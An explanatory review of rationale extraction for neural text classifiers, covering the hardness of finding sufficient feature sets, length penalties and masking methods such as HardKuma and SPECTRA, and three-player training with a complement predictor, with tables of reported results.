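Finding a short rationale remains hard in the worst case even if the guarantee only has to hold with some probability. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) studied sets of features that preserve the output with probability at least $\delta$ when the other features are random. Deciding whether such a set of a given size exists is complete for the class $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$, which combines a search over sets with a counting problem for each set.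 They also showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest set's size, where $d$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ here is any positive number. Returning the entire input already comes within a factor of $d$, so no efficient method can guarantee a much better factor.

If the other words are replaced with a fixed mask token, each check takes only one run of the classifier. Bassan, Eliav and Gur proved that finding the shortest set is still NP-complete. The difficulty comes from the number of candidate sets. A 300-word review has about 4.5 million sets of three words, which a computer can try one by one, but more than $10^{18}$ sets of ten.

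Methods that delete one word at a time avoid this explosion but miss some short sets. In the sentence about the good food, deleting either "not" or "bad" alone changes the prediction, while deleting both restores it. Bassan, Huang and Katz show that, for this reason, step-by-step deletion can stop at a set that still contains a smaller valid one. This problem doesn't arise when the goal is a single set of features that works on average over a whole dataset, because adding features then never makes the set worse. Their algorithm finds a subset-minimal set of that kind in polynomial time. Such a set is useful for a table with fixed columns but offers little for text, where the word in the fifth position varies from document to document.

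### Training a network to output short sufficient sets

Hardness results describe the worst case over all networks, so another option is to train a network whose sufficient sets are easy to find. Bassan, Eliav and Gur do this with sufficient subset training, in which the network produces a prediction and a score between 0 and 1 for every token. Tokens that score at least 0.5 form the rationale. The network then runs again with the other tokens replaced, and the training loss penalises changed predictions and long rationales.

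They trained BERT, a 2018 language model, in this way on IMDB film reviews and on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For comparison, they ran two older methods, Anchors and SIS, on normally trained versions of the model. Both are post-hoc methods, which extract a rationale afterwards for a classifier that read the whole input. Anchors searches for words that hold a prediction steady under random changes, and SIS searches for small sufficient subsets. The table gives the average rationale length and the share of test texts for which the prediction stayed the same when mask tokens replaced everything outside the rationale.

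| Method | IMDB, tokens selected | IMDB, prediction kept | SNLI, tokens selected | SNLI, prediction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.1% | 39.6% | 10% | 40.2% |
| SIS | 22.6% | 97.9% | 12.7% | 49.3% |
| Sufficient subset training | 29.0% | 98.1% | 39% | 95.9% |

On SNLI the trained network is far more reliable than either alternative, though its rationales are about three times as long as those of SIS. On IMDB it is only as reliable as SIS, and its rationales are again longer, but it takes about a millisecond per review while SIS takes 15 seconds. Accuracy fell slightly, by 0.9 percentage points on IMDB and 0.3 on SNLI, and training took twice the computation.

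With random words as fillers, the predictions stayed the same on about 95 per cent of texts in both datasets, but the rationales grew to 50 per cent of the tokens on IMDB and 54 per cent on SNLI. The length penalty may have had little effect at those lengths. In a separate test on handwritten digits, Bassan, Eliav and Gur found that the selected share settles at 50 per cent when the penalty is close to zero, because the random starting scores put about half the features above the threshold. However, the text example they print does pick out sensible phrases such as "really hard".

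The sets were much shorter for images. On the digits, 1.4 per cent of the pixels were enough to preserve the prediction in 99 per cent of cases under small adversarial changes to the rest, with no loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, 0.5 per cent of the pixels were enough in 81 per cent of cases, and accuracy fell by 4.7 points. These figures do not measure completeness, because the loss has no term for what remains outside the rationale. On the four-word text, this loss would favour $\{a,b\}$ over $\{a,b,c\}$ because the pair is shorter.

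## Training for sufficiency with a limit on length

In sufficient subset training, one network produces both the prediction and the rationale. The older and more common design, the select-then-predict model, uses a selector to choose tokens and a predictor to classify the text from those tokens alone. Researchers usually train the two together on labelled texts without human-marked rationales, so the training loss alone determines what counts as a good selection.

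If that loss measures only sufficiency, it does not limit the rationale's length. A rationale cannot contain more information about the label than the text it comes from, so keeping the whole text always reaches the lowest possible loss. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, point out that nothing then prevents the selector from keeping every word, which makes the model an ordinary text classifier. Some shorter rationales may reach the same loss, and then the length depends on chance in training. Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, trained a model whose selector favoured unbroken phrases but did not control length. Across five runs with different random seeds, the average share of words kept ranged from 3 to 98 per cent on beer reviews, and from 14 to 100 per cent on single sentences from film reviews.

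### Prediction loss, length and continuity

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the loss that most later work modifies. The selector reads the text $x$, gives each word a probability of being kept, and draws a mask $z$. The predictor $f$ sees only the kept words and estimates the label $y$. The cost of the mask is

$$\|f(z\odot x)-y\|^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|.$$

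The first term is the prediction loss, which is squared error because the labels are ratings; for class labels, it would be cross-entropy. The second term adds $\lambda_1$ for every kept word, and the third adds $\lambda_2$ each time the mask switches on or off. Lei and colleagues describe a sufficient rationale as one that gives nearly the same prediction as the full text. However, the loss measures error against the true rating $y$, so it follows the label-based definition of sufficiency and does not compare the two predictions.

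Their main data were beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They tried values of $\lambda_1$ from 0.0002 to 0.0004 and set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$. At $\lambda_1=0.0003$, the penalty for keeping all 145 words of an average review is about 0.044. The penalty for keeping twenty words in two phrases is 0.0084, made up of 0.006 for the words and 0.0024 for the four switches. The difference of 0.035 is about four times the mean squared error of their full-text predictor, 0.0087, so dropping most of the review lowers the total loss even if the error doubles.

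The model selected 14 per cent of the words as rationales for appearance, and 96 per cent of these were in sentences that people had marked as being about appearance. For smell and palate, with 7 per cent selected, the figures were 95 and 80 per cent. These figures measure only precision, so a selector that picked one relevant word per review could score 100 per cent. Lei and colleagues also trained a model to find similar questions on a technical help forum. Its mean average precision, which measures how well it ranks the similar questions, was 54.6 with about 12 per cent of the words and 53.0 with the full body of the question.

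For the beer rationales, they first had to select reviews in which the ratings of different aspects were less correlated. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy model of a review to show why this matters. The sentence about smell, the sentence about palate and the overall verdict each predict the smell rating correctly 90 per cent of the time. If the length limit allows only one of them, the loss is the same whichever is chosen, although only the first is about smell. The paper therefore adds a requirement that the same predictor remain optimal in different subsets of the data, such as reviews of different brands of beer.

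### Training through a yes-or-no mask

Training has to lower the average loss over all the masks that the selector might draw. A 145-word review has more than $10^{43}$ possible masks, too many to average over directly. Ordinary backpropagation doesn't work either, because it relies on how the loss responds to a tiny change in each parameter, and a tiny change in a word's probability usually leaves the drawn mask unchanged.

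Lei and colleagues use the score-function gradient, also called REINFORCE, which follows from an identity:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb E[\text{cost}(z)]=\mathbb E\bigl[\text{cost}(z)\,\nabla\log p(z\mid x)\bigr].$$

The right-hand side can be estimated from samples alone. The training program draws a few masks, computes the loss for each, and adjusts the selector to make masks with lower loss more likely relative to the others. This estimate is unbiased but noisy, because each mask gets a single loss, and a useful word selected with twenty useless ones is assigned the same loss as they are. When Guerreiro and Martins trained such a model on hotel reviews and took the best unbroken span as the rationale, its classification F1 ranged from 0.34 to 0.72 across five seeds. They also found that these models often kept either everything or nothing.

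Relaxed samples avoid the problem by replacing the yes-or-no draw with a number between 0 and 1. For a word with probability $p_t$, the Gumbel-Softmax method computes

$$\tilde z_t=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}+\varepsilon_t}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature. The noise doesn't depend on the selector's parameters, so gradients can flow through the formula to $p_t$. A low temperature pushes the values towards 0 and 1 but never quite there, and the predictor therefore sees traces of every word during training. The straight-through version rounds the values before passing them to the predictor and uses the unrounded formula only for the gradient. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still trains its selector this way.

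Bastings and colleagues wanted exact zeros and usable gradients at once. They start from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1 and has two shape parameters, $a$ and $b$, that the selector sets for each word. They stretch the interval slightly, for example to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and then clip anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. A draw from this *HardKuma* distribution takes three steps from a uniform random number $u$:

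$$k=\bigl(1-(1-u)^{1/b}\bigr)^{1/a},\qquad t=-0.1+1.2\,k,\qquad z=\min(1,\max(0,t)).$$

With $a=b=0.5$, a draw of $u=0.1$ gives $t=-0.06$ and so $z=0$, while $u=0.5$ gives $z=0.575$ and $u=0.9$ gives $z=1$. The word gets exactly 0 about 16 per cent of the time and exactly 1 about 21 per cent of the time. Clipped draws pass no gradient from the prediction loss, but the probability of a zero has a simple formula. The length term can therefore use the expected number of kept words, $\sum_t(1-P(z_t=0))$, which is differentiable and can be computed exactly without sampling.

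This also makes it possible to aim for a length. Instead of fixing the price $\lambda$ per word, Bastings and colleagues adjust it during training (a Lagrangian relaxation):

$$\max_\lambda\min_{\phi,\theta}\;\text{prediction loss}+\lambda\,(R-r).$$

Here $\phi$ and $\theta$ are the parameters of the selector and the predictor, $R$ is the expected share of text kept, and $r$ is the target share. The weight on the length penalty rises while the selector keeps more than the target and falls while it keeps less. Adjusting the penalty this way made the older yes-or-no selectors unstable, and in some runs they kept every word.

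On the beer reviews, HardKuma's precision was 98, 97 and 90 per cent for appearance, smell and palate, at nearly the same lengths as before. On film-review sentences with five sentiment classes, it kept about 40 per cent of the words and had a test accuracy of 45.8 per cent, compared with 42.2 for the score-function model and 47.4 for a classifier given the full text. HardKuma did better in a rerun reported in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021), reaching 47.3 per cent with a quarter of the words, while the score-function model reached 43.3 per cent with slightly fewer. These counts include every word with a mask value above zero, even if the predictor receives it at a tenth of its strength.

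### Four ways of imposing sparsity

| Method | Formula | Text with little evidence | Text with much evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per token | $\lambda\sum_t z_t$ | Few tokens, possibly none | More tokens, if each lowers the loss by at least $\lambda$ |
| Distance from a target proportion | $\lambda\,\bigl\lvert\tfrac1n\sum_t z_t-s\bigr\rvert$ | Filler up to the share $s$ | Evidence beyond $s$ becomes costly |
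| Information bottleneck | $\beta\sum_j \mathrm{KL}(\theta_j\,\Vert\,\pi)$ | Probabilities stay near $\pi$ | More than $\pi$, if the loss falls enough |
| Hard budget | $\sum_t z_t\le B$ | Up to $B$ tokens, with no charge for filler | No room beyond $B$ tokens |

A penalty of $\lambda$ per token suits texts that differ in how much evidence they contain, but nobody knows in advance what rationale length a given $\lambda$ will produce. The penalty also discourages selecting redundant evidence. If a review makes the same complaint five times, the first mention may lower the prediction loss by more than $\lambda$ and the other four by less.

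The target penalty makes the length predictable. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses Chang and colleagues' version with an added continuity term. With $s=0.15$, the penalty for a 200-word review is zero at 30 words. If only 8 words concern the smell of the beer, adding 22 irrelevant words lowers the penalty. If 60 words concern it, the selector leaves out half of them unless including them improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. Liu and colleagues aimed for 15 per cent on four datasets where people had marked between 8.9 and 18.5 per cent of the words. At about that length, a standard selector and predictor correctly classified 78 per cent of the reviews for a beer's appearance and 97 per cent for a hotel's cleanliness.

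Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, derive their length term from a general principle of compression, that a representation should contain as little information as possible about the input and as much as possible about the label. Their selector gives each sentence $j$ a probability $\theta_j$, and the loss is

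$$\mathbb E\bigl[-\log q(y\mid m\odot x)\bigr]+\beta\sum_j\Bigl[\theta_j\log\frac{\theta_j}{\pi}+(1-\theta_j)\log\frac{1-\theta_j}{1-\pi}\Bigr].$$

Here $m$ is the drawn mask, $q$ is the predictor's probability for the label, and $\pi$ is the share of sentences the researcher wants to keep. The term in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the selector's probability is from $\pi$. At $\pi=0.2$, the penalty is zero for a probability of 0.2, 0.22$\beta$ for certain rejection and 1.61$\beta$ for certain selection. If the selector is certain about every sentence, the total is therefore a fixed amount plus 1.39$\beta$ for each sentence kept, which is again a penalty per sentence. In general, this added penalty is $\beta\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$ per sentence kept. It is zero at $\pi=0.5$ and becomes a reward above that, which is why Paranjape and colleagues require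 $\pi$ to be below one half.

They compared this loss with a plain penalty per sentence and with a cap, $\lambda\max(0,\|m\|-\pi)$, which penalizes only the excess over $\pi$. After training, every model kept the same share $\pi$ of sentences, choosing the highest-ranked, so the classification scores below (weighted F1, in per cent) compare the methods at equal length. All the models used BERT.

| Dataset | Share kept | Price per sentence | Cap | Information bottleneck | Full text | Human rationale |
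|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 20% | 83.1 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 89.5 | 91.8 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 25% | 59.7 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 66.8 | 76.6 |
| Movies (film reviews) | 40% | 78.6 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 91.0 | 97.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 20% | 62.5 | 63.7 | 65.2 | 65.6 | 85.9 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 20% | 38.9 | 44.7 | 46.3 | 52.1 | 71.7 |

The information bottleneck scores highest of the three length terms on every dataset but never matches a model that reads the full text. A model that reads only human-marked rationales scores higher than the full-text model, so the shortfall comes from failing to find the right sentences rather than from the length limit. Part of the human rationales' advantage may come from annotators knowing the answer when they marked the text.

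Paranjape and colleagues also trained a model with no length term and applied the limit only after training. The cap and the information bottleneck did better than this model, but the plain length penalty scored lower on MultiRC (59.7 against 60.1) and Evidence Inference (38.9 against 43.0), even though they write that methods with a length term consistently did better.

In masks drawn from selectors trained with the information bottleneck, the average share selected stayed within two percentage points of $\pi$ on all five datasets. With the cap, it fell to 4 per cent on BoolQ and 10 per cent on Evidence Inference, although the target for both was 20 per cent. This is probably because the penalty applies to each drawn mask. If a selector gives each sentence in a twenty-sentence text a 0.2 probability of being selected, it exceeds the 20 per cent cap in 37 per cent of draws, and lowering the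 probabilities reduces the penalty.

Paranjape and colleagues also suggest that their loss adapts better to texts with different amounts of evidence, because the number of selected sentences varied more from text to text. But longer rationales tend to vary more in length anyway, and on four of the five datasets the variance grew proportionally less than the average length did. The greater variation therefore doesn't establish that the loss adapts better.

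A hard budget takes the limit out of the loss and builds it into the selection step. In SPECTRA, the selector gives each token a score $s_i$, and an optimisation layer solves

$$\max_{z\in[0,1]^L}\;\sum_i s_iz_i+\sum_i r_i z_iz_{i+1}-\tfrac12\|z\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i z_i\le B.$$

The $r_i$ are small bonuses for keeping neighbouring tokens together. The squared term makes the solution change gradually with the scores, which allows exact gradients without sampling. If four tokens have scores of 1.6, 1.1, 0.4 and −0.5, the budget is two tokens and there are no bonuses, the mask is 1, 0.85, 0.15 and 0. At test time, Guerreiro and Martins sharpen the scores so that the mask is close to 1, 1, 0 and 0.

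A selector can choose less text than the budget allows by giving tokens negative scores. The next table shows classification F1 at different budgets, each from a single training run, with full-text averages over five runs for comparison.

| Budget | Film-review sentences | News topics | IMDB film reviews | Hotel location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.578 | 0.870 | 0.891 | 0.875 |
| 5% | 0.726 | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.867 |
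| 10% | 0.799 | 0.915 | 0.891 | 0.890 |
| 20% | 0.803 | 0.918 | 0.891 | 0.895 |
| Full text | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

A 2 per cent limit reduces accuracy most on single sentences, because 2 per cent of a text under fifty words is less than one word. On IMDB, the classifier is almost equally accurate with six words from a 300-word review as with sixty, so accuracy doesn't help in choosing between those two rationales.

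Guerreiro and Martins found the hard budget much steadier than HardKuma, though not always better. On beer reviews, SPECTRA's overlap with human-marked text, scored from 0 to 1, stayed between 0.56 and 0.68 over five seeds, while HardKuma's ranged from 0 to 0.90 because some runs selected nothing. On hotel reviews, HardKuma's average of 0.52 was well above SPECTRA's 0.37. Chang and colleagues use a stricter budget, selecting one unbroken chunk of fixed length from every text. Such chunks are easy to read but can lower performance. For one of the score-function models on IMDB, taking the best chunk instead of the best separate words lowered the F1 from 0.84 to 0.65.

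### Diminishing returns from further evidence

The flat IMDB scores illustrate a general weakness of training for sufficiency. Liu and colleagues give the example of a restaurant comment, "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much." Either half is enough to predict a positive label, so once the selector has found one, adding the other hardly improves the prediction, even though a person would mark both.

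Suppose each half adds 2 to the predictor's log-odds for *positive*, starting from even odds. The first half raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.88 and lowers the cross-entropy from 0.69 to 0.13. The second raises the probability to 0.98 and lowers the cross-entropy by only another 0.11. With a penalty of 0.02 per word, keeping the five words of the first half adds 0.10 to the loss, much less than it reduces the cross-entropy. Keeping the six words of the second half as well adds 0.12, slightly more than the reduction, so the total loss rises.

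Part of this effect comes from the flattening of the logistic function at high probabilities. Liu and colleagues show that it can also arise from the information itself. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are two parts of a rationale and $I$ is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the label, then

$$I(Y;R_2\mid R_1)=I(Y;R_1,R_2)-I(Y;R_1)\le I(Y;R_2)$$

whenever the two parts together tell no more than the sum of what each tells alone. This condition holds for redundant evidence. It fails for words that matter only jointly, such as "not" and "bad", where the second word can add more than the first did.

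To test the argument, Liu and colleagues took the passages that people had marked in beer and hotel reviews and replaced some of the tokens with random ones from elsewhere in the same review. They then fed the results to a predictor they had trained in the standard way. In the beer reviews about smell, as the share of genuine tokens grew, accuracy rose and cross-entropy fell quickly up to about 60 per cent, and more slowly after that. A selector that has found that much of the passage therefore gets little guidance towards the rest.

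Some losses level off even more abruptly. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026), which selects tiles from scanned microscope slides, includes the term $\max(\tau-p_y,0)$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class given the selected tiles. This term is zero once $p_y$ reaches the threshold $\tau$, although the ordinary cross-entropy used alongside it continues to fall slightly. A separate loss penalizes evidence left in the unselected tiles.

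Liu and colleagues replace the selector's prediction loss altogether. The predictor contains an encoder, which turns the rationale $Z$ into a vector before the final classification. They train the selector to make that vector long by minimising

$$-\log\|\mathrm{Enc}(Z)\|_2,$$

while the predictor continues to learn from cross-entropy. The two networks take turns, and the target penalty on length stays in place. The idea comes from work on unfamiliar inputs, which found that a trained network tends to give them shorter vectors. A trained weight matrix responds to only some directions in its input space. Text with features that the network has learned to use lies partly along those directions and produces a long vector, while irrelevant text is nearly perpendicular to them and produces a short one.

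In the test with replaced tokens, the vector kept getting longer as the marked passage became more complete, and grew faster towards the end. Liu and colleagues also derive proportional growth for a single linear layer, but they assume that every useful dimension contributes equally, which they admit may not hold in reality. Even with proportional growth, their loss would have diminishing returns because of its logarithm. A second unit of evidence would lower the loss by 0.69, and a fifth would lower it by 0.22. These returns still diminish much more slowly than those of cross-entropy, which shrinks roughly exponentially once the predictor is confident.

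The next table gives each method's F1 score, in per cent, for overlap with human-marked words when the method selects about 15 per cent of the text. The encoders are small recurrent networks, and the scores are averages over five seeds.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Best earlier variant | Vector length | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 66.5 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer, smell | 65.8 | 67.6 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
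| Hotel, service | 46.8 | 47.1 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 | 36.5 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

Combining cross-entropy with vector length does best, perhaps because cross-entropy gives a strong signal early in training and vector length gives one later. For service, Liu and colleagues report a relative gain of 5.1 per cent from vector length alone, but they calculate it from the combination's score of 49.5, and the correct figure is 3.2 per cent. The gain for smell is uncertain because the cross-entropy model's score had a standard deviation of 10.4 points across seeds. The hotel scores are low partly because of the chosen rationale length. People marked only 8.9 per cent of the words for cleanliness, so a 15 per cent rationale that contained all of them would still score only about 75.

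Classification accuracy also rose, from 78.2 to 82.3 per cent for appearance and from 81.7 to 86.9 per cent for smell, but by less than a point on the hotel reviews. The method also worked on photographs, where the task was to tell water birds from land birds, and overlap with the bird's outline rose from 35.0 to 49.1. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the cross-entropy selector had chosen a small part of the bird and a large area of water.

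F1 here measures plausibility, meaning agreement with human annotations, not faithfulness. If a predictor needs only "The food is very delicious" to reach its decision, a rationale with just those words may be faithful and still get a lower F1 for omitting "I like it very much". Like the loss in sufficient subset training, the new loss ignores the text outside the rationale, so a selector can score well on it even when that text still reveals the label.

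## Training for completeness with a second predictor

A training loss that penalises evidence outside the rationale needs a measure of how much the remaining text, the complement, reveals about the label. Two research groups independently arrived at the same measure in 2018 and 2019. They trained a second classifier, the complement predictor, to recover the label from the complement. The selector's loss is then lower for masks that make the first predictor accurate and the second inaccurate. Later papers call this a three-player game.

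### Highlighting every insult in a comment

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018), in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, trained a model to highlight personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. If a rationale showed only one of several insults, a user might conclude that the rest of the comment was acceptable. Their selector minimises

$$[f(x,z)-y]^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_1\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|+\lambda_3\,[f_2(x,1-z)-f_2(x,0)]^2.$$

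The first three terms are those of Lei and colleagues, with $y$ as the comment's attack score between 0 and 1. The fourth term uses the complement predictor, $f_2$, and is zero when $f_2$ gives the same output for the leftover text as for a fully blanked text. The target is therefore the output of $f_2$ without any information, as in Bharti and colleagues' definition of necessity.

The complement predictor can, however, classify a comment by its blanks instead of its remaining words. If the selector blanks out only insults, a comment with many blanks must have contained insults. To remove this clue, Carton and colleagues sort each training batch by attack score and give half the comments a mask from the opposite end of the list. Harmless comments then often have many blanks and hostile ones few, so the complement predictor has to rely on the words.

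Forty students marked the attacks in 1,089 comments for evaluation. Adding the complement predictor raised recall, the share of marked words that the rationale contained, from 0.49 to 0.58. Precision stayed at 0.48, so the rationales must have grown by roughly a fifth.

The gain was modest partly because the model without the complement predictor already selected more than its loss required. When a rationale had several phrases, Carton and colleagues removed them one at a time, and the loss fell in 65 per cent of cases. They suggest that the selector included extra phrases because missing one that mattered would have raised the loss sharply. With the complement predictor, the share was 47 per cent.

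### The margin loss and one training step

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* builds the game around the label-based definitions of sufficiency and completeness. Let $\mathcal L_p$ be the cross-entropy of the predictor on the rationale and $\mathcal L_{\text{comp}}$ that of the complement predictor on the leftover text. Each predictor minimises its own loss. The selector minimises

$$\mathcal L_p+\lambda_g\max(\mathcal L_p-\mathcal L_{\text{comp}}+h,\,0)+\lambda_s\max\Bigl(\sum_i z_i-s,\,0\Bigr)+\lambda_c\max\Bigl(\sum_i|z_i-z_{i-1}|-c,\,0\Bigr).$$

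The second term is the margin loss. It is positive until the complement predictor's loss exceeds the predictor's by $h$, and zero from then on. The last two terms penalise only the excess over the limits on length and on switches. (The paper writes $\mathcal L_c$ for both the complement predictor's loss and the continuity penalty, and has a stray minus sign in front of the cross-entropies.)

For the restaurant review, with the label *negative* and $h=0.4$, one training step might go as follows.

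1. The selector draws a mask that keeps only "cold".
2. The predictor gives *negative* a probability of 0.80 from that word, a loss of 0.22. The complement predictor gives it 0.78 from the other nineteen words, a loss of 0.25.
3. Each predictor adjusts its weights to lower its own loss.
4. The margin loss is $0.22-0.25+0.4=0.37$, and the selector's update makes this mask less likely relative to masks with a lower total loss.

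One such mask keeps "cold" and "ignored". If the predictor now gives 0.90 and the complement predictor 0.45, their losses are 0.11 and 0.80, and the margin loss is zero.

The complement predictor keeps learning, so it measures something different from ERASER's completeness score. ERASER's score uses a fixed classifier and is high when removing the two complaints leaves only the note about a pretty, warm room. If text like this remains mostly from negative reviews, a complement predictor can learn that faint praise among blanks indicates a negative review, and its loss will fall again.

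In training, Yu and colleagues updated the selector with the score-function gradient and replaced both cross-entropies in the formula with accuracy to keep the rewards bounded. The reward is therefore the same whether the complement predictor gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

### What the theorem guarantees

Yu and colleagues prove that a selector whose masks meet all their conditions (sufficiency, completeness with margin $h$, and the limits $s$ and $c$) is a global optimum of the selector's loss. If the predictors are ideal, $\mathcal L_p$ equals $H(Y\mid R)$ and $\mathcal L_{\text{comp}}$ equals $H(Y\mid R^c)$. $\mathcal L_p$ then can't fall below $H(Y\mid X)$, and it reaches that value only if the rationale is sufficient. The margin loss is zero only if the rationale is complete, and the last two terms are zero only if it stays within the limits. A selector that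 meets every condition therefore minimises every term. By the same reasoning, if such a selector exists, every other global optimum also meets the conditions.

But the theorem doesn't cover constants that no selector can satisfy together. Take the four-word text again, in which either whole pair, $\{a,b\}$ or $\{c,d\}$, raises the output from 0.5 to 0.95. Suppose the two predictors give these same outputs, the limit is two words, and $h$ is at most 0.64. Leaving continuity aside, the losses are:

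| Rationale | $\mathcal L_p$ | $\mathcal L_{\text{comp}}$ | Margin loss | Words over the limit | Selector's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{a,b\}$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | $h$ | 0 | $0.05+\lambda_g h$ |
| $\{a,c\}$ | 0.69 | 0.69 | $h$ | 0 | $0.69+\lambda_g h$ |
| $\{a,b,c\}$ | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0 | 1 | $0.05+\lambda_s$ |

The best mask exceeds the length limit if $\lambda_s$ is smaller than $\lambda_g h$, and keeps to the limit but sacrifices completeness if $\lambda_s$ is larger. The theorem doesn't help in choosing these weights. The pair $\{a,c\}$ is never the best mask, even though its complement is uninformative, because the margin loss compares the two predictors and the pair itself is equally uninformative.

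The assumption of ideal predictors matters more for the complement predictor than for the predictor. An imperfect classifier's cross-entropy is higher than the true conditional entropy. In the predictor, this makes a rationale look less sufficient than it is, which is a conservative error, but in the complement predictor it makes the rationale look more complete than it is.

Such errors can be large. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text encoders against an adversary that predicted the author's demographic group from the encoded sentence. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance on development data, but a new classifier trained on the finished encodings did substantially better on the same data. By analogy, testing completeness requires training a new classifier on the text the selector leaves out, after the selector has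 finished training.

### The results of 2019

Yu and colleagues ran their experiments with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that transformers have since largely replaced. One task used only the part of each beer review about appearance, with rationales of about eight words split into four pieces. The other task was to sort the relation between two marked words in a sentence into one of 19 classes, with rationales of about six words split into three pieces. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

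| Selector | Beer, rationale | Beer, complement | Relations, rationale | Relations, complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every word | 87.1 | 51.3 | 77.8 | 4.9 |
| Random words | 74.3 | 83.1 | 51.8 | 64.9 |
| Lei and colleagues | 81.4 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 36.8 |
| The same, with complement predictor | 82.9 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 30.9 |
| Label-aware | 87.0 | 85.8 | 75.2 | 56.6 |
| The same, with complement predictor | 85.3 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 29.1 |

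Adding the complement predictor to Lei and colleagues' selector lowered complement accuracy on beer reviews by only 1.4 points, and sampling error alone is about one point for each figure with this many reviews. Yu and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on the complement for the models trained without a complement predictor, but for the others they seem to have used the complement predictor from the game. Elazar and Goldberg found that this kind of adversary gives estimates that are too optimistic. The beer result is therefore weak evidence that the method removed any information from the complement. The 5.9-point drop on relations is more convincing.

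Most of the label information still remains in the complement. On the beer task, accuracy is 51.3 per cent with no text, 73.2 per cent with the complement and 87.1 per cent with the full text, so the complement provides 61 per cent of the improvement over guessing. Some of that may come from the positions of the blanks, since the paper does not describe swapping masks to rule this out.

An ordinary selector chooses words without the label they should support as input. For their label-aware selector, Yu and colleagues first trained a classifier on the full text, then gave its predicted label to the selector as an extra input. Accuracy from the rationale rose to 87.0, almost matching the full text, but accuracy from the complement also rose, to 85.8. Removing eight random words would have removed more evidence. The predictor was probably getting much of its answer from label encoding, where,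 for example, the selector keeps a full stop in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones. Adding the complement predictor reduced complement accuracy to 73.6 and lowered rationale accuracy by 1.7 points.

The full beer reviews, which discuss several aspects, allow a comparison with human annotations. When the selectors kept 20 per cent of the words, adding the complement predictor raised recall from 79.98 to 85.16 per cent for the 2016 selector of Lei and colleagues, and from 59.63 to 79.40 per cent for the label-aware selector. Even with the complement predictor, the label-aware selector had slightly lower recall than the 2016 selector had without it.

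Yu and colleagues also asked two people to guess the sentiment of appearance reviews in which asterisks covered the rationale. When the rationales came from the model of Lei and colleagues, the two people were right 63.5 per cent of the time and reported having too few clues for 43.5 per cent of the reviews. When the rationales came from the label-aware selector trained against a complement predictor, the figures were 58.0 and 54.0 per cent. The two models differ in both selector and loss, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the complement predictor. The human results also understate how much sentiment information remains in the uncovered text, because a trained network reached 73.6 per cent accuracy in the condition where people reached 58.0.

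### Difficulties in training three networks

An additional experiment on matching questions from a technical help forum went less well. With 20 per cent of the words selected, mean average precision was 48.6 from the rationale and 46.1 from the complement, compared with 51.6 from the full text and 39.0 from an empty one. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the many informative words in each question and to their training procedure.

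Keeping the game stable required training in three stages. The first stage trained a classifier on full questions. The second froze that classifier and used it as both predictors while the selector learned, and the third trained everything together. The best development score often came after only a few epochs of the third stage, which left the selector little time to respond to an adversary that was also learning.

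Training from scratch was worse, possibly because the selector works differently in training and testing. In training, it samples words according to their probabilities, but at test time it keeps only words with a probability above 0.5. Early in training, hardly any word reaches 0.5, so the test-time rationale is empty and the development score doesn't change. The score therefore can't be used to detect when the predictor starts to overfit.

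Another problem, which also affects two-network models, is interlocking. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) describe how a predictor can adapt too quickly to the noisy choices of an untrained selector, after which both settle on a poor solution. They compared models with and without a complement predictor on film reviews and invasion biology abstracts.

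| Measure | Films, without | Films, with | Biology, without | Biology, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification F1 | 0.930 | 0.955 | 0.753 | 0.703 |
| Sufficiency score (lower is better) | −0.024 | 0.003 | −0.052 | 0.017 |
| Completeness score (higher is better) | 0.210 | 0.354 | 0.367 | 0.472 |
| Overlap with human marks, F1 | 0.508 | 0.465 | 0.270 | 0.286 |

The complement predictor improved completeness and worsened sufficiency on both datasets. It lowered agreement with human annotators for the films and raised it slightly for the abstracts. These scores average over 19 rationale lengths and use the probability of the correct class. The models have different classifiers, so part of each difference may come from how those classifiers react to missing words.

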